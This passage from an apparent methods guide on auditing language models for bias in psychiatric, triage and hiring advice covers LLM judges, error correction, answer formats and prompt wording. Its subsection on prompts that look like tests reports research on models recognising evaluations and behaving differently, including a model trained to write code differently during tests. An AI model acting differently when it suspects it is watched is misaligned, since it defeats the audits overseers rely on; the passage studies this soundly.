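One of the answers came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which received the clinician's version of the binge-eating vignette and the question about procedures. It replied that no procedure was established for the disorder. It then listed the usual first treatments, including two kinds of psychotherapy and the stimulant lisdexamfetamine, and added that some patients might benefit from an SSRI (a common type of antidepressant) or the drug topiramate. It also warned against using weight-loss surgery mainly to treat binge eating. Four steps turned answers like this into data:

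1. A judge, the language model GPT-5.6 Luna, copied out the name of every treatment or resource in the answer. Here it found 16.
2. The judge gave each one a stance: recommended, neutral (mentioned for information only), advised against, or mixed (recommended for one use and discouraged for another). A person who coded the same answer marked ten options as recommended and six as advised against.
3. A program matched the names to the prepared lists, using a dictionary of brand names and abbreviations. Lisdexamfetamine has an entry on the medication list. "SSRI" does not, because it is a class of drugs.
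4. The researchers counted an option as recommended unless the answer advised against it.

The last step groups neutral and mixed mentions with recommendations. Flathers and colleagues argue that someone who asks for options may take any option in the reply as a suggestion. This is reasonable, but the grouping makes "recommended" a broad category. The judge's instructions broaden it further by including treatments suggested only if others fail.

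The judge extracted 494,328 mentions from all the answers, and 91.2% of them counted as recommended. Only 40.2% matched an option on the lists. The rest were mostly drug classes, support organisations, laboratory tests and other things the lists did not cover. A model that tells patients to ask about "a stimulant" and tells clinicians to consider lisdexamfetamine would therefore show a gap for that drug, even though the advice is similar.

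### Checking the judge against people

Eight members of the research team checked the judge's work on 300 answers, with two coding each answer independently. They could see the names the judge had extracted but not the stances it had assigned. On the first 100 answers, the coders often disagreed about whether an option was recommended or only mentioned, so the researchers clarified the coding guide. They kept the other 200 answers for the final test.

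Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.84 between the two people and 0.83 between the judge and the people when they coded only whether an answer advised against an option. It fell to 0.61 and 0.67, respectively, when they coded all four stances. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another human coder, and people also found the finer distinctions hard.

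The coders also recorded whether each answer advised seeing a professional. Two people agreed on 77% of answers, but that percentage is inflated because most answers contain this advice, so coders would often match by chance. Alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.39. The judge found the advice in 85% of the answers, and the human coders found it in 74%.

The judge found an estimated 98% of the treatments. Flathers and colleagues warn that this figure is probably too high, because coders could confirm a highlighted name in two clicks but had to find and copy a missing one to report it. The judge was also one of the 41 models being audited, and the coders came from the team that designed the study.

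Some auditors code answers by hand instead of using a model judge. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, two researchers read all 9,600 of GPT-4's nursing plans, marked which of eight themes each contained, and settled disagreements by discussion. They found, for example, that plans for older patients included family support more often (an adjusted relative risk of 1.62). Hand coding is practical for eight themes, but much less so for half a million mentions of treatments. It can also introduce errors, because people can read answers about different groups differently.

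### The same drug for three kinds of user

Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved for binge-eating disorder. The table shows how often the 41 models recommended it for that vignette. Each percentage comes from 123 answers, three per model.

| Question | To a clinician | To a caregiver | To a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you recommend? | 92% | 36% | 18% |
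| Are there any medications you would recommend? | 91% | 83% | 79% |

Most models thus recommend the drug to patients who ask about medication but rarely mention it to patients who ask for general advice. On the open question, 25 of the 41 models recommended it in all three answers to the clinician and in none of the three to the patient. Only four models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, recommended it to everyone.

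The ratings suggest that the models omitted the drug for some reason other than considering it unsuitable. Twenty of the models that rated the lists never recommended it to the patient on the open question, but on average those 20 rated it +2.2 for the patient and +2.0 for the clinician's case. An auditor who used only the ratings, or only the direct question, would have concluded that clinicians and patients receive nearly the same advice.

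A gap of 74 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. But all the answers concern one vignette, so the gap could be much larger or smaller for another description of binge eating.

Flathers and colleagues also report a confound. The clinician's version names the diagnosis in all 17 condition vignettes, while the caregiver's names it in six and the patient's in seven. In this case, the clinician writes "binge eating disorder", while the patient describes binge eating four or five nights a week without naming a disorder. The models may therefore have responded to the diagnosis rather than to the person asking. The versions also differ in style, since the clinician writes in clipped medical notes and the patient makes spelling mistakes.

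The answers to the direct question are some evidence against the simplest form of this explanation. Given the same description and no diagnosis, the models recommended the drug to patients 79% of the time, so they could usually connect the symptoms with the treatment. A stated diagnosis could still make them more likely to mention a drug unprompted.

In the vignette on obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), the patient names the disorder and the caregiver does not, yet antipsychotic drugs appeared in 35 of 246 answers to the patient, 47 of 246 to the caregiver and 211 of 246 to the clinician. If the diagnosis were the main cause of the difference, the answers to the patient should have been closer to those given to the clinician. This is only one vignette, and its versions differ in other ways. A proper test would include clinician, caregiver and patient versions, each with and without the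 diagnosis.

The gap may be harmful, since a patient who has never heard of lisdexamfetamine will not know to ask about it. But stimulants carry significant risks for people with bulimia or anorexia, who can also lose control of their eating. Flathers and colleagues point out that recommending the drug is safe only if the model can tell these disorders apart based on what the patient writes, an ability their audit did not test.

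### Recommendations that come with conditions

A yes-or-no count records "take this first" and "consider this if two other drugs fail" as the same recommendation. For generalized anxiety, the models recommended each of three benzodiazepines, sedatives that can cause dependence, in 19% to 30% of answers to the open and medication questions. They rated the same drugs between −0.3 and −0.6, compared with +2.9 for the antidepressant sertraline. These figures make it look as though the models recommended drugs they rated poorly.

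The wording of the answers mostly resolves the contradiction. Flathers and colleagues searched the text around each mention of a benzodiazepine for signs of caution and found them in 539 of 541 answers. A typical answer to a clinician suggested clonazepam for two to four weeks while an antidepressant takes effect. The ratings covered only each drug's suitability as an initial or main treatment, so a low rating is compatible with recommending the drug for short-term use.

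However, that search counted terms such as "long-term", "limited" and any mention of a number of weeks, even when they appeared a line or two away from the drug's name. A remark that an antidepressant takes four to six weeks to work could have counted as caution about a benzodiazepine. The true share of cautious answers is probably still high, but 539 of 541 is likely an overestimate.

The results for OCD are similar. The models recommended the antipsychotics aripiprazole and risperidone in 85% and 83% of answers to clinicians, but rated them −0.4 to −0.3 as first treatments. Of the 293 answers that mentioned either drug, 291 presented it as an addition to another treatment or as an option after a partial response. The yes-or-no count also doesn't capture that answers to clinicians included a dose more often (80 of 211) than answers to caregivers and patients (4 of 82).

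The choice of question can lead models to make conditional recommendations. Models recommended deep brain stimulation, which requires surgery to implant electrodes, for OCD in 95% of answers to the question about procedures and 13% of answers to the open question. They rated it −1.8 as a first treatment, and in most answers they reserved it for patients whom other treatments had not helped. Across all conditions, 136 of the 777 options that models recommended in at least 5% of answers to the specific questions had a negative average rating, compared with 8 of 239 for the open question.

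An auditor could keep most of this information by recording one of three outcomes for each drug: recommended now, recommended under a condition, or not recommended. A separate field could record the condition, such as "after another drug fails" or "for a few weeks only". More categories would probably lower agreement between coders, as the four stances did, so the auditor would have to validate the categories separately.

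### Brand names

Some features of an answer are simple enough to count without a judge. Flathers and colleagues searched all 35,055 answers for three drugs and their best-known brands. The table shows how often answers naming each drug used its brand name, alone or alongside the generic name.

| Drug and brand | To clinicians | To caregivers | To patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 17% | 29% | 35% |
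| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 13% | 31% | 37% |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 67% | 85% | 85% |

Among answers that named lisdexamfetamine, nearly a third of those given to caregivers and patients used only the brand name, compared with 8% of those given to clinicians. A patient who reads such an answer may not know that the drug has another name.

Flathers and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results whether this pattern comes from marketing or from a shift to everyday language for lay readers. When asked for apps, the models recommended Headspace and Calm, two popular meditation apps, for every vignette, including the two that probably called for no treatment. The researchers are equally cautious about the cause of this. The outputs would look the same whether companies tried to influence the models, later stages of training had side effects, or the products appear often in the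 training text. The section on comparing outputs with training text discusses the causes of brand preferences.

### How a judge's errors change a gap

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy on a yes-or-no question. Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that it marks a true recommendation as a recommendation. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that it correctly marks an answer without one. If p is the true rate of recommendations, then

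observed rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first term counts the true recommendations that the judge finds, and the second counts its false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that an imperfect judge overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, for example, the observed rate is too high whenever the true rate is below 75%.

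The effect on a gap depends on whether the judge is equally accurate for both groups. In the invented audit, the true rates could be 40% for group A and 46% for group B. The table shows what an auditor would observe with different judges, all with a specificity of 0.95.

| Sensitivity for A | Sensitivity for B | Observed rate for A | Observed rate for B | Observed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
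| 1.00 | 1.00 | 43.0% | 48.7% | 5.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 41.0% | 46.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 41.0% | 41.8% | 0.8 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 37.0% | 46.4% | 9.4 |

When the judge is equally accurate for both groups, the gap shrinks by a factor of Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.9 in the second row. This makes a real difference harder to detect but does not reverse it. If the judge misses more of the recommendations to group B, perhaps because those answers are more hedged, the gap almost disappears. If the sensitivity for group B fell below about 0.83, the gap would reverse. Unequal accuracy can also create a gap where none exists. If both true rates were 40%, sensitivities of 0.95 and 0.85 would produce a false difference of 4 points, and collecting more answers would make the auditor more confident in it.

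A simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide to this problem. Three simulated annotators recorded harmful side effects in a drug trial. One made random errors, which weakened the drug's estimated effect to 0.62. The other two were more accurate overall, but their errors were concentrated in one group of patients. One missed side effects mainly among treated patients, which gave an estimate of 0.37. The other missed them mainly among untreated patients, which gave an estimate of 1.43.

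The judge's accuracy on psychiatric advice is likely to differ by kind of user, because the models gave clinicians doses but hedged with patients. Flathers and colleagues' agreement figures combine the three kinds of user, so they don't show whether the judge was less accurate on answers to patients. When both human coders marked an option as advised against, the judge counted it as recommended about 14% of the time (roughly 40 of 293 options). These cases account for practically all of its errors on the two-way classification, so the recommendation rates are probably somewhat too high for drugs that models often warn against.

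This error hardly affects the lisdexamfetamine result, because the models almost never advised against the drug. Missed names matter more, and the word search helps check for them. Across the open and medication questions combined, the search found the drug in 265 answers to caregivers and patients, which matches the published percentages, and in 240 answers to clinicians, where the percentages imply about 225. If the judge or the matching program missed those 15 answers, the true gap between clinicians and patients is slightly larger than the published one.

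### Correcting for the judge

An auditor who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who proposed it for medical tests in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to use it when the judge is a language model. People label a sample of answers. The auditor compares their labels with the judge's to estimate Se and Sp, then puts these estimates into the formula. For group B in the third row of the table, the formula gives (0.418 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 0.46, which is the true rate.

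The correction works only with the right values for each group. If the auditor estimated a sensitivity of 0.95 on answers about group A and used it for both groups, the corrected gap would be 0.9 points instead of the true 6. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing estimates can reverse a comparison. When Fiedler compared two models on biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, the judges were much worse at grading one model's answers than the other's. With shared estimates, one corrected comparison confidently favoured the wrong model.

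Fiedler recommends calculating Youden's J, which is Se + Sp − 1, separately for each model being compared. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than guessing. Any correction will be unstable if J is low, and the auditor should not use the same estimates of Se and Sp for models whose J clearly differs. The same applies to groups of patients or kinds of user. Finding no significant difference in J is not enough to justify sharing estimates, because a small labelled sample could easily miss a real difference.

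Another method, PPI++, takes the average human label in the labelled sample and adjusts it according to how far the judge's rate in the full set differs from its rate in that sample. In Fiedler's simulations, its confidence intervals contained the true difference between models about as often as they should, even when the judge's accuracy differed between models. However, the method still needs human-labelled answers from each model.

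An auditor may need many labelled answers. In one example, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 to get a confidence interval less than 10 points wide for a single rate. In the invented audit with unequal sensitivities, suppose the auditor labelled 200 answers for each group, half of them true recommendations. Uncertainty about the judge's accuracy alone would still give the estimated gap a standard error of about 3 points, half the size of the gap the auditor wants to measure.

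Lee and colleagues also asked whether it would be better for people to label answers for the audit directly, without a judge. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the correction more precise than human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A model judge is therefore most useful when the categories are simple enough for it to make few errors, or when the auditor needs counts for far more outcomes than people could label.

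### Forced choices and open answers

Making the model reply with a letter or a single word avoids the judge's errors, but it can change the result. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated an earlier finding that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. The earlier study had required the model to choose one of four letters without asking questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six other models the same cases in several formats. The table covers the four emergency vignettes behind the 51.6% figure.

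| Format | Answers scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt, with a letter | 17% |
| Patient's message, with a free-text answer | 50% |
| Same patient's message, with a letter | 21% |

Every free-text answer that scored too low fell into the category "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". For a patient with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, the answers typically advised checking glucose and ketones now, getting seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high. The two judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore conditional advice like this. As with the benzodiazepines, reducing each answer to a single category left out an important part of the advice. Across all 60 vignettes in the study, about 60% of the free-text answers recommended more urgent care depending on something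 the patient had to check or report.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored, because each format produced a new answer. They could have tested the scoring alone by having people and judges code the same free-text answers under different rules. The judges disagreed with each other on 11.5% of the answers to the patients' messages, so scoring contributed some uncertainty.

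In an earlier experiment by the same team, the forced choice made some models look worse. Given an asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to reply with a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in none of the letter runs and all 25 of the free-text runs, while two Claude models chose it every time in both formats. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) also found that multiple choice helped some smaller models and hurt another. Because the effect varies by model, an auditor cannot apply a standard adjustment for the format.

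Answer options can also give a model information. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that removing the options from medical exam questions lowered the accuracy of twelve models by an average of 31.3 percentage points. Recognising the right drug on a list is easier than thinking of it, which may partly explain why models that never mentioned lisdexamfetamine to patients still rated it highly.

Audits of bias have the same problem. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked three small models the same questions as multiple choice, agreement ratings and open questions. In one example, a girl finds a mathematics class too easy and a boy fears he will fail it. When asked who is bad at mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B picked the girl from a list of options, but answered "neither of them" without the list. Changing the format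 sometimes reversed the ranking of results, so an auditor's choice of format could change which model appears most biased.

The formats do not always give different results. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) tested whether seven models favored or disfavored China, first with an immediate forced choice and then after the models had written out their reasoning. Six models leaned the same way both times, and the seventh was close to neutral both times. This departs less from forced choice than free text does, because the models still had to choose A or B at the end. An auditor who plans to use forced choices can also put a sample of the vignettes to the model as open questions and have people code the answers, to check whether the gap between groups remains.

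## Wording and setting: whether test prompts predict real use

An audit can differ from ordinary use in the wording of its questions as well as in offering a fixed menu of answers. Patients misspell words and ramble, and an employer's software may surround a résumé with text about the company. An audit estimates a rate over the prompts the auditor used, and its external validity is the extent to which that estimate also holds for the prompts people send in ordinary use.

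Suppose the auditor in the invented audit tested 2,000 vignettes, 1,600 in tidy prose and 400 in hurried messages full of mistakes. The model favours group B by 2 percentage points in the tidy vignettes and 8 points in the hurried ones, so the audit reports a gap of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 points. If 70% of real messages are hurried, the gap in real use is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2 points. In general,

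gap in use − gap in audit = Σ (share in use − share in audit) × gap for that type of prompt

where the sum runs over all types of prompt. The error is zero if the audit has the same mix of prompts as real use, or if the model's gap is the same for every type. The confidence interval does not cover this error, and more vignettes in the same proportions would not reduce it.

### Typos, extra spaces and colourful language

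*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) measured how far wording alone changes medical advice. The researchers took about 200 patient messages, some from cancer cases that GPT-4 had written and the rest from a Reddit forum for medical questions. They left out conditions specific to one sex and made nine altered versions of each message. They used simple rules to add typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or to put everything in upper or lower case. They used a small model, Llama-3-8B, to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to rewrite the message in uncertain language ("kind of", "maybe") or colourful language ("wow", "really"). The uncertain version represents patients with health anxiety, while typos and extra spaces represent people with limited English or little experience with computers.

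GPT-4, two Llama-3 models and a medical model, Palmyra-Med, answered each message three times. Llama-3-8B then coded whether each answer recommended that the patient manage at home, visit a clinic, or get a test or other resource. Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the rate at which answers changed between identical runs. The table shows the results for managing at home, in percentage points above that rate. The last column uses clinicians' answers, which were available for most cases.

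| Change to the message | Answers that changed | Changes toward managing at home | Wrong changes toward managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, all nine changes to the prompts increased advice to self-manage by 7 to 9%. In the paper, that figure refers to answers that changed in either direction, and the nine results range from 5.4 to 12.9 points. The published averages are 7.3 points for all changed answers and 4.6 for those that changed toward managing at home. If both are shares of all cases, about 2.8% of answers changed the other way, and the rate of self-management advice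 rose by only about 2 points. By the same calculation, advice to see a clinician fell by nearly 5 points.

Colourful language had the largest effect, but that effect is the hardest to interpret. A doctor might reasonably treat a patient's tone as a sign of distress, and Llama-3-8B may have changed more than the tone. Extra spaces carry no medical information, so their 6.4-point effect is better evidence that models respond to details that should not matter.

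The changes affected women more in some respects. With extra spaces, the models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher for women than for men. Across most of the nine changes, the models stopped advising a clinic visit more often for women than for men, including for women who needed one. But the women and men in these messages were different people with different complaints, which could explain part of the gap. When the researchers removed all gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender, similar gaps appeared between the patients guessed to be women and those guessed to be men. The models may have treated patients according to the gender they inferred, or they may have handled certain complaints badly and associated those complaints with women.

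In a further test on 1,333 exam-style cases, seven of the changes lowered diagnostic accuracy by an average of 7.5 points when the model read a written case and 7.6 points when it questioned a simulated patient. These two figures are almost the same, although MIT News describes the problem as more pronounced in conversation.

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared four models with 36 medical students on 800 texts and concluded that changes of gender and style affect models more than people. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they measured stability by mutual information, which is how much the answer to one version reveals about the answer to another. This measure is necessarily low when answers hardly vary, and the models almost never recommended managing at home. A model that answers "yes" in 2% of cases cannot score above 0.10, even if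 it answers both versions identically every time, while a student who answers "yes" in 40% can score up to 0.67. The models' low scores may therefore reflect how little their answers varied overall, rather than sensitivity to gender and style. In another test, the students were less stable than the models, recommending managing at home over 30% more often when AI-written summaries replaced the original cases.

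### Stated gender and implied gender

Swapping "he" for "she" leaves the rest of a message as its author wrote it. An auditor can use the swap to separate the gender a message states from the gender its other contents suggest. The table gives an invented example of how often a model might advise emergency care.

| Who wrote the message | Message says "man" | Message says "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| A man | 30% | 29% |
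| A woman | 21% | 20% |

The stated gender accounts for the 1-point difference between columns, and everything else in the message accounts for the 9-point difference between rows. An audit that compared only the columns would report almost no bias.

Pan (2025), in *Evaluating Differences in GPT-4 Treatment by Gender in Healthcare Applications*, an MIT thesis, applied this kind of design to GPT-4 and had people evaluate the answers. The answers differed by the original patient's gender. Answers to women more often recommended supportive resources, and answers to men more often advised emergency care. The models also tended to understate urgency for women and exaggerate it for men.

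This does not isolate writing style, because "everything else in the message" includes the medical problem. If more of the men had written about chest pain, they should have received more emergency advice. To rule that out, an auditor would have to compare messages about the same problem at the same severity, or have clinicians judge each message's urgency without knowing who wrote it. Pan also found that language models used as judges disagreed with the human raters, particularly about errors and relative urgency, so a cheaper audit with a model judge might have produced a different result.

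### Hiring prompts with and without a company

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether models that look fair on bare prompts stay fair when the prompt resembles a real hiring task. They used 111 real résumés from information technology and changed the names to signal race and gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the main results are averages over the four.

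On bare prompts, the four open-weight models they tested (models whose weights anyone can download) had racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less in the share of candidates they would interview. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changed in a less predictable way:

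| Prompt | Racial gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Bare prompt, yes-or-no answer | Near zero |
| Meta's details, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 points |
| Meta's details, reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| Meta's details, reasoning, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% | The gap returned |

Gaps in these tests favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. The paper's headline figure is a difference of up to 12 points. Some combinations of model, context and anti-bias instruction reached 15 points, but that is the most extreme of many results.

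Meta's text praises diversity, but gaps of a similar size remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases about it, so the praise doesn't seem to explain the direction of the gaps. The models' explanations didn't reveal the cause either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

These results show that a bare prompt can miss a large bias, but a realistic prompt does not always reveal one. When the models were allowed to reason, the gap disappeared, then returned when the selection rule was added. The rule may matter partly because it creates more borderline cases. The tests were also only partly realistic because they lacked job descriptions, which a real screening system would almost certainly have.

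Other findings have held when the setting changed. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes a version of Gaebler and colleagues' school audit with 11 models. The slight advantage for women and minority applicants persisted when the researchers described the school district as mostly White instead of diverse, reworded the instructions or removed the interview transcripts. Because only some tendencies are stable across settings, an auditor has to vary the setting to find out whether a particular one is.

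### Labels, names and writing style

The way an auditor signals identity also changes what the audit measures. Each common signal brings other information with it.

| Signal | Advantage | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label ("a Black woman") | The model cannot miss it | Suggests that identity is relevant, or that the prompt is a test |
| First name or full name | Common in real documents | Suggests social class, age, religion or region |
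| College or club | Survives the removal of names | Suggests prestige, region, field of study or political interests |
| Writing style or dialect | Present in ordinary messages | Suggests education, mood or fluency, and may alter the meaning |

Names suggest a person's class and age because parents' choices vary with income, education and fashion. "Mildred" suggests an older woman than "Madison". A model that rates Mildred lower for a job in technology may be responding to age, and an audit of gender that compared "Mildred" with "Jason" would confuse age with gender. Auditors can use many names per group, match them on typical birth year and parents' education, and check that no single name produces the result, as "Greg Baker" did in the pain audit described earlier.

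Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added membership in a college's alumni network. They compared Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, with Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same cities and have broadly similar academic standing. With Meta's details in the prompt, the models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The researchers acknowledge that prestige, location and academic focus could contribute to the gap. Their best evidence that race matters came from the models' internal activity. They used a separate set of texts to find patterns associated with race, and when they neutralised those patterns, the gap shrank. An auditor with only black-box access couldn't have run that check.

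An audit's result can depend on how the prompt signals gender. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) found that GPT-4o associated ADHD symptoms with women when the prompt mentioned gender explicitly, but its answers were nearly even when the cue was implicit. The paper cautions that its tasks may measure different behaviours, so neither result is necessarily the true one.

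A label experiment changes one phrase and holds everything else fixed, so even a perfectly isolated label effect differs from the effect of belonging to the group. Real members of two groups also differ in how they write, which problems they report and how often they mention their identity. In an invented example, adding the label "immigrant" to a message lowers the rate of clinic referrals by 6 percentage points, but only 5% of immigrants mention their status. If the model doesn't infer it otherwise, the label lowers the referral rate for all immigrants by 0.3 points. Suppose spelling mistakes also lower the rate by 5 points, and appear in 40% of immigrants' messages and 20% of other people's. Mistakes then add 1 point to the gap between the groups, even though the model responds identically to everyone's mistakes. A label audit would measure the 6-point effect accurately but miss the effect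 of spelling, which contributes more to the gap.

The purpose of the audit determines which of the two matters. A label experiment suits the legal or ethical question of whether the model treats identical cases differently because of race. To find out whether immigrants receive worse advice, an auditor needs messages that immigrants wrote and some measure of what each person needed.

### Prompts that look like tests

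Another problem with tidy vignettes is that a model may recognise them as tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Because the researchers asked directly, they treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted.

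Models rarely mention in their answers that they recognize a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could tell test prompts from real ones by reading the internal activity of six open-weight models, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of each. But when the same models answered questions from a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model had noticed the test, so an auditor who searched the answers for words such as "test" would find very little. Commercial models sometimes mention being tested much more often. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a new model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

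A model that recognises a test may change its answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models shifted their estimates toward the good cause. When the researchers began each prompt with a sentence saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour, the bias shrank for almost all models, fell nearly to zero for Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

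Betley and colleagues conclude that their original results were probably not caused by models recognising a test, because if the models had recognised it, the sentence would have made no difference. But other audits could find no bias in a model that is biased in ordinary use if their prompts reveal their purpose.

Other evidence points to smaller effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked that they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, also distinguishes noticing a test from changing behaviour because of it. These findings are compatible with the larger effects, because an explicit announcement is a much stronger cue than a passing suspicion, and a model might voice a suspicion only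 after it has settled on an answer. None of this work measured how recognising a test affects a demographic gap in medical advice, so its effect on the audits in the earlier sections is unknown.

An auditor can measure the effect of test recognition by adding an announcement that the prompt is a test, like Betley and colleagues', to a random half of the vignettes. If the gap between groups is smaller in that half, the model's treatment of the groups depends on whether it recognises a test, and a small gap on easily recognised prompts is poor evidence of fairness. If the gap is the same in both halves, either recognition has no effect or the model had already recognised the vignettes without the announcement as a test. Sending each group's version of a vignette in a separate request also helps, because the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study usually identified side-by-side copies as a test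 of bias.

Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write code differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did in ordinary use. This method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on commercial models whose weights are private.

### Prompts from real conversations

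The most direct remedy is to draw the prompts from real conversations with models. Public collections such as WildChat contain many of these. An auditor can pick the medical questions, change one attribute in each, and send both versions to the model. The prompts then contain real users' mistakes, missing facts and odd requests, and they should look less like a test.

Public logs are still a biased sample because they contain only conversations that people agreed to share. Li and colleagues warn that their own pool of public conversations is unlikely to match any company's traffic. Companies have better data, but privacy rules and commercial interests make them reluctant to share it. Real messages are also harder to edit than test prompts. If a woman mentions her pregnancy, the auditor cannot simply change her gender, and a clinician has to check case by case that the changed attribute is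 irrelevant. Real messages also come without a correct answer, so judging which group the model treats wrongly requires more clinical work.

Longer conversations add another difficulty, because some other model wrote the earlier replies. Auditors commonly delete the last reply and have the model under audit write a new one. Li and colleagues tested how well this disguises the source. The identity of the original model accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed, and regenerating up to nine messages did not remove the effect. Single questions avoid this problem, but they leave out everything a model might learn about a person over a long exchange.

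### Reweighting to the user population

An auditor who cannot sample real conversations may still know roughly how common each type of prompt is in them. The auditor can then estimate the gap separately for each type and average the estimates, weighting each by that type's share of real use. In the example at the start of this section, this changes the estimated gap from 3.2 points to 6.2.

The price is precision. With one run per version and the variances of the earlier worked audit, the unweighted estimate has a standard error of 1.4 points. The reweighted one has

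√(0.3² × 0.39 / 1,600 + 0.7² × 0.39 / 400) = 0.022, or 2.2 points,

because most of the weight now rests on only 400 vignettes. The audit has become as imprecise as one with about 780 vignettes in the right proportions. An auditor who knows the shares in advance should therefore write more vignettes of the common types.

Reweighting also depends on the audit covering the types of message people send. If the audit contains no messages in Spanish, reweighting cannot show how the model treats Spanish speakers. The hurried vignettes must also resemble real hurried messages, and vignettes with typos added by a program may not. The company usually has to supply each type's share of real messages. Without those shares, the auditor can report the gap for each type and let readers apply their own weights, or state the range of overall gaps that any mix of types could produce, which is 2 to 8 points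 in the example.

### Testing the finished product

People mostly use language models through products, which add text to the question before it reaches the model. This text usually includes a system prompt (standing instructions from the company) and may include notes from earlier conversations and pages from a web search. A request through the API often contains none of these. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, adding Meta's careers page was enough to produce a gap, so a hospital's instructions could plausibly do the same.

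Earlier exchanges can also affect a model's answers. *Same Facts, Different Updates* asked models to divide a medical resource between two people, then presented the case again with one extra sentence about the patients. It reports that the second answer can depend on whether the first is still in the conversation. An API audit that starts a new conversation for each prompt cannot detect such an effect, or a bias that appears only after the product has remembered a user's religion or income.

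Testing the product captures these effects, but the auditor loses much of the control that makes output audits convincing. Each invented user needs a separate account with a plausible history, and the auditor has to keep the product's memory of one test from affecting the next. Search results can change between the two prompts in a pair, so the auditor should send them close together, in random order, and repeat the pair on different days. Companies may limit the number of requests or forbid automated ones, which makes an audit of thousands of cases slow or impossible. If a gap appears, the auditor cannot tell whether it came from the model, the system prompt, the memory or the search results.

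As a practical compromise, an auditor can run the large audit through the API, with realistic context that varies from case to case, and repeat a few hundred pairs in the product. With 300 pairs, one run per version and the same variances, the product test has a standard error of 3.6 points. It could detect a gap of about 10 points, which is enough to catch a change like Mistral's, but it is too imprecise to confirm that a 3-point gap is the same in the API and the product.

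## Changing models: whether the audited model is the one in service

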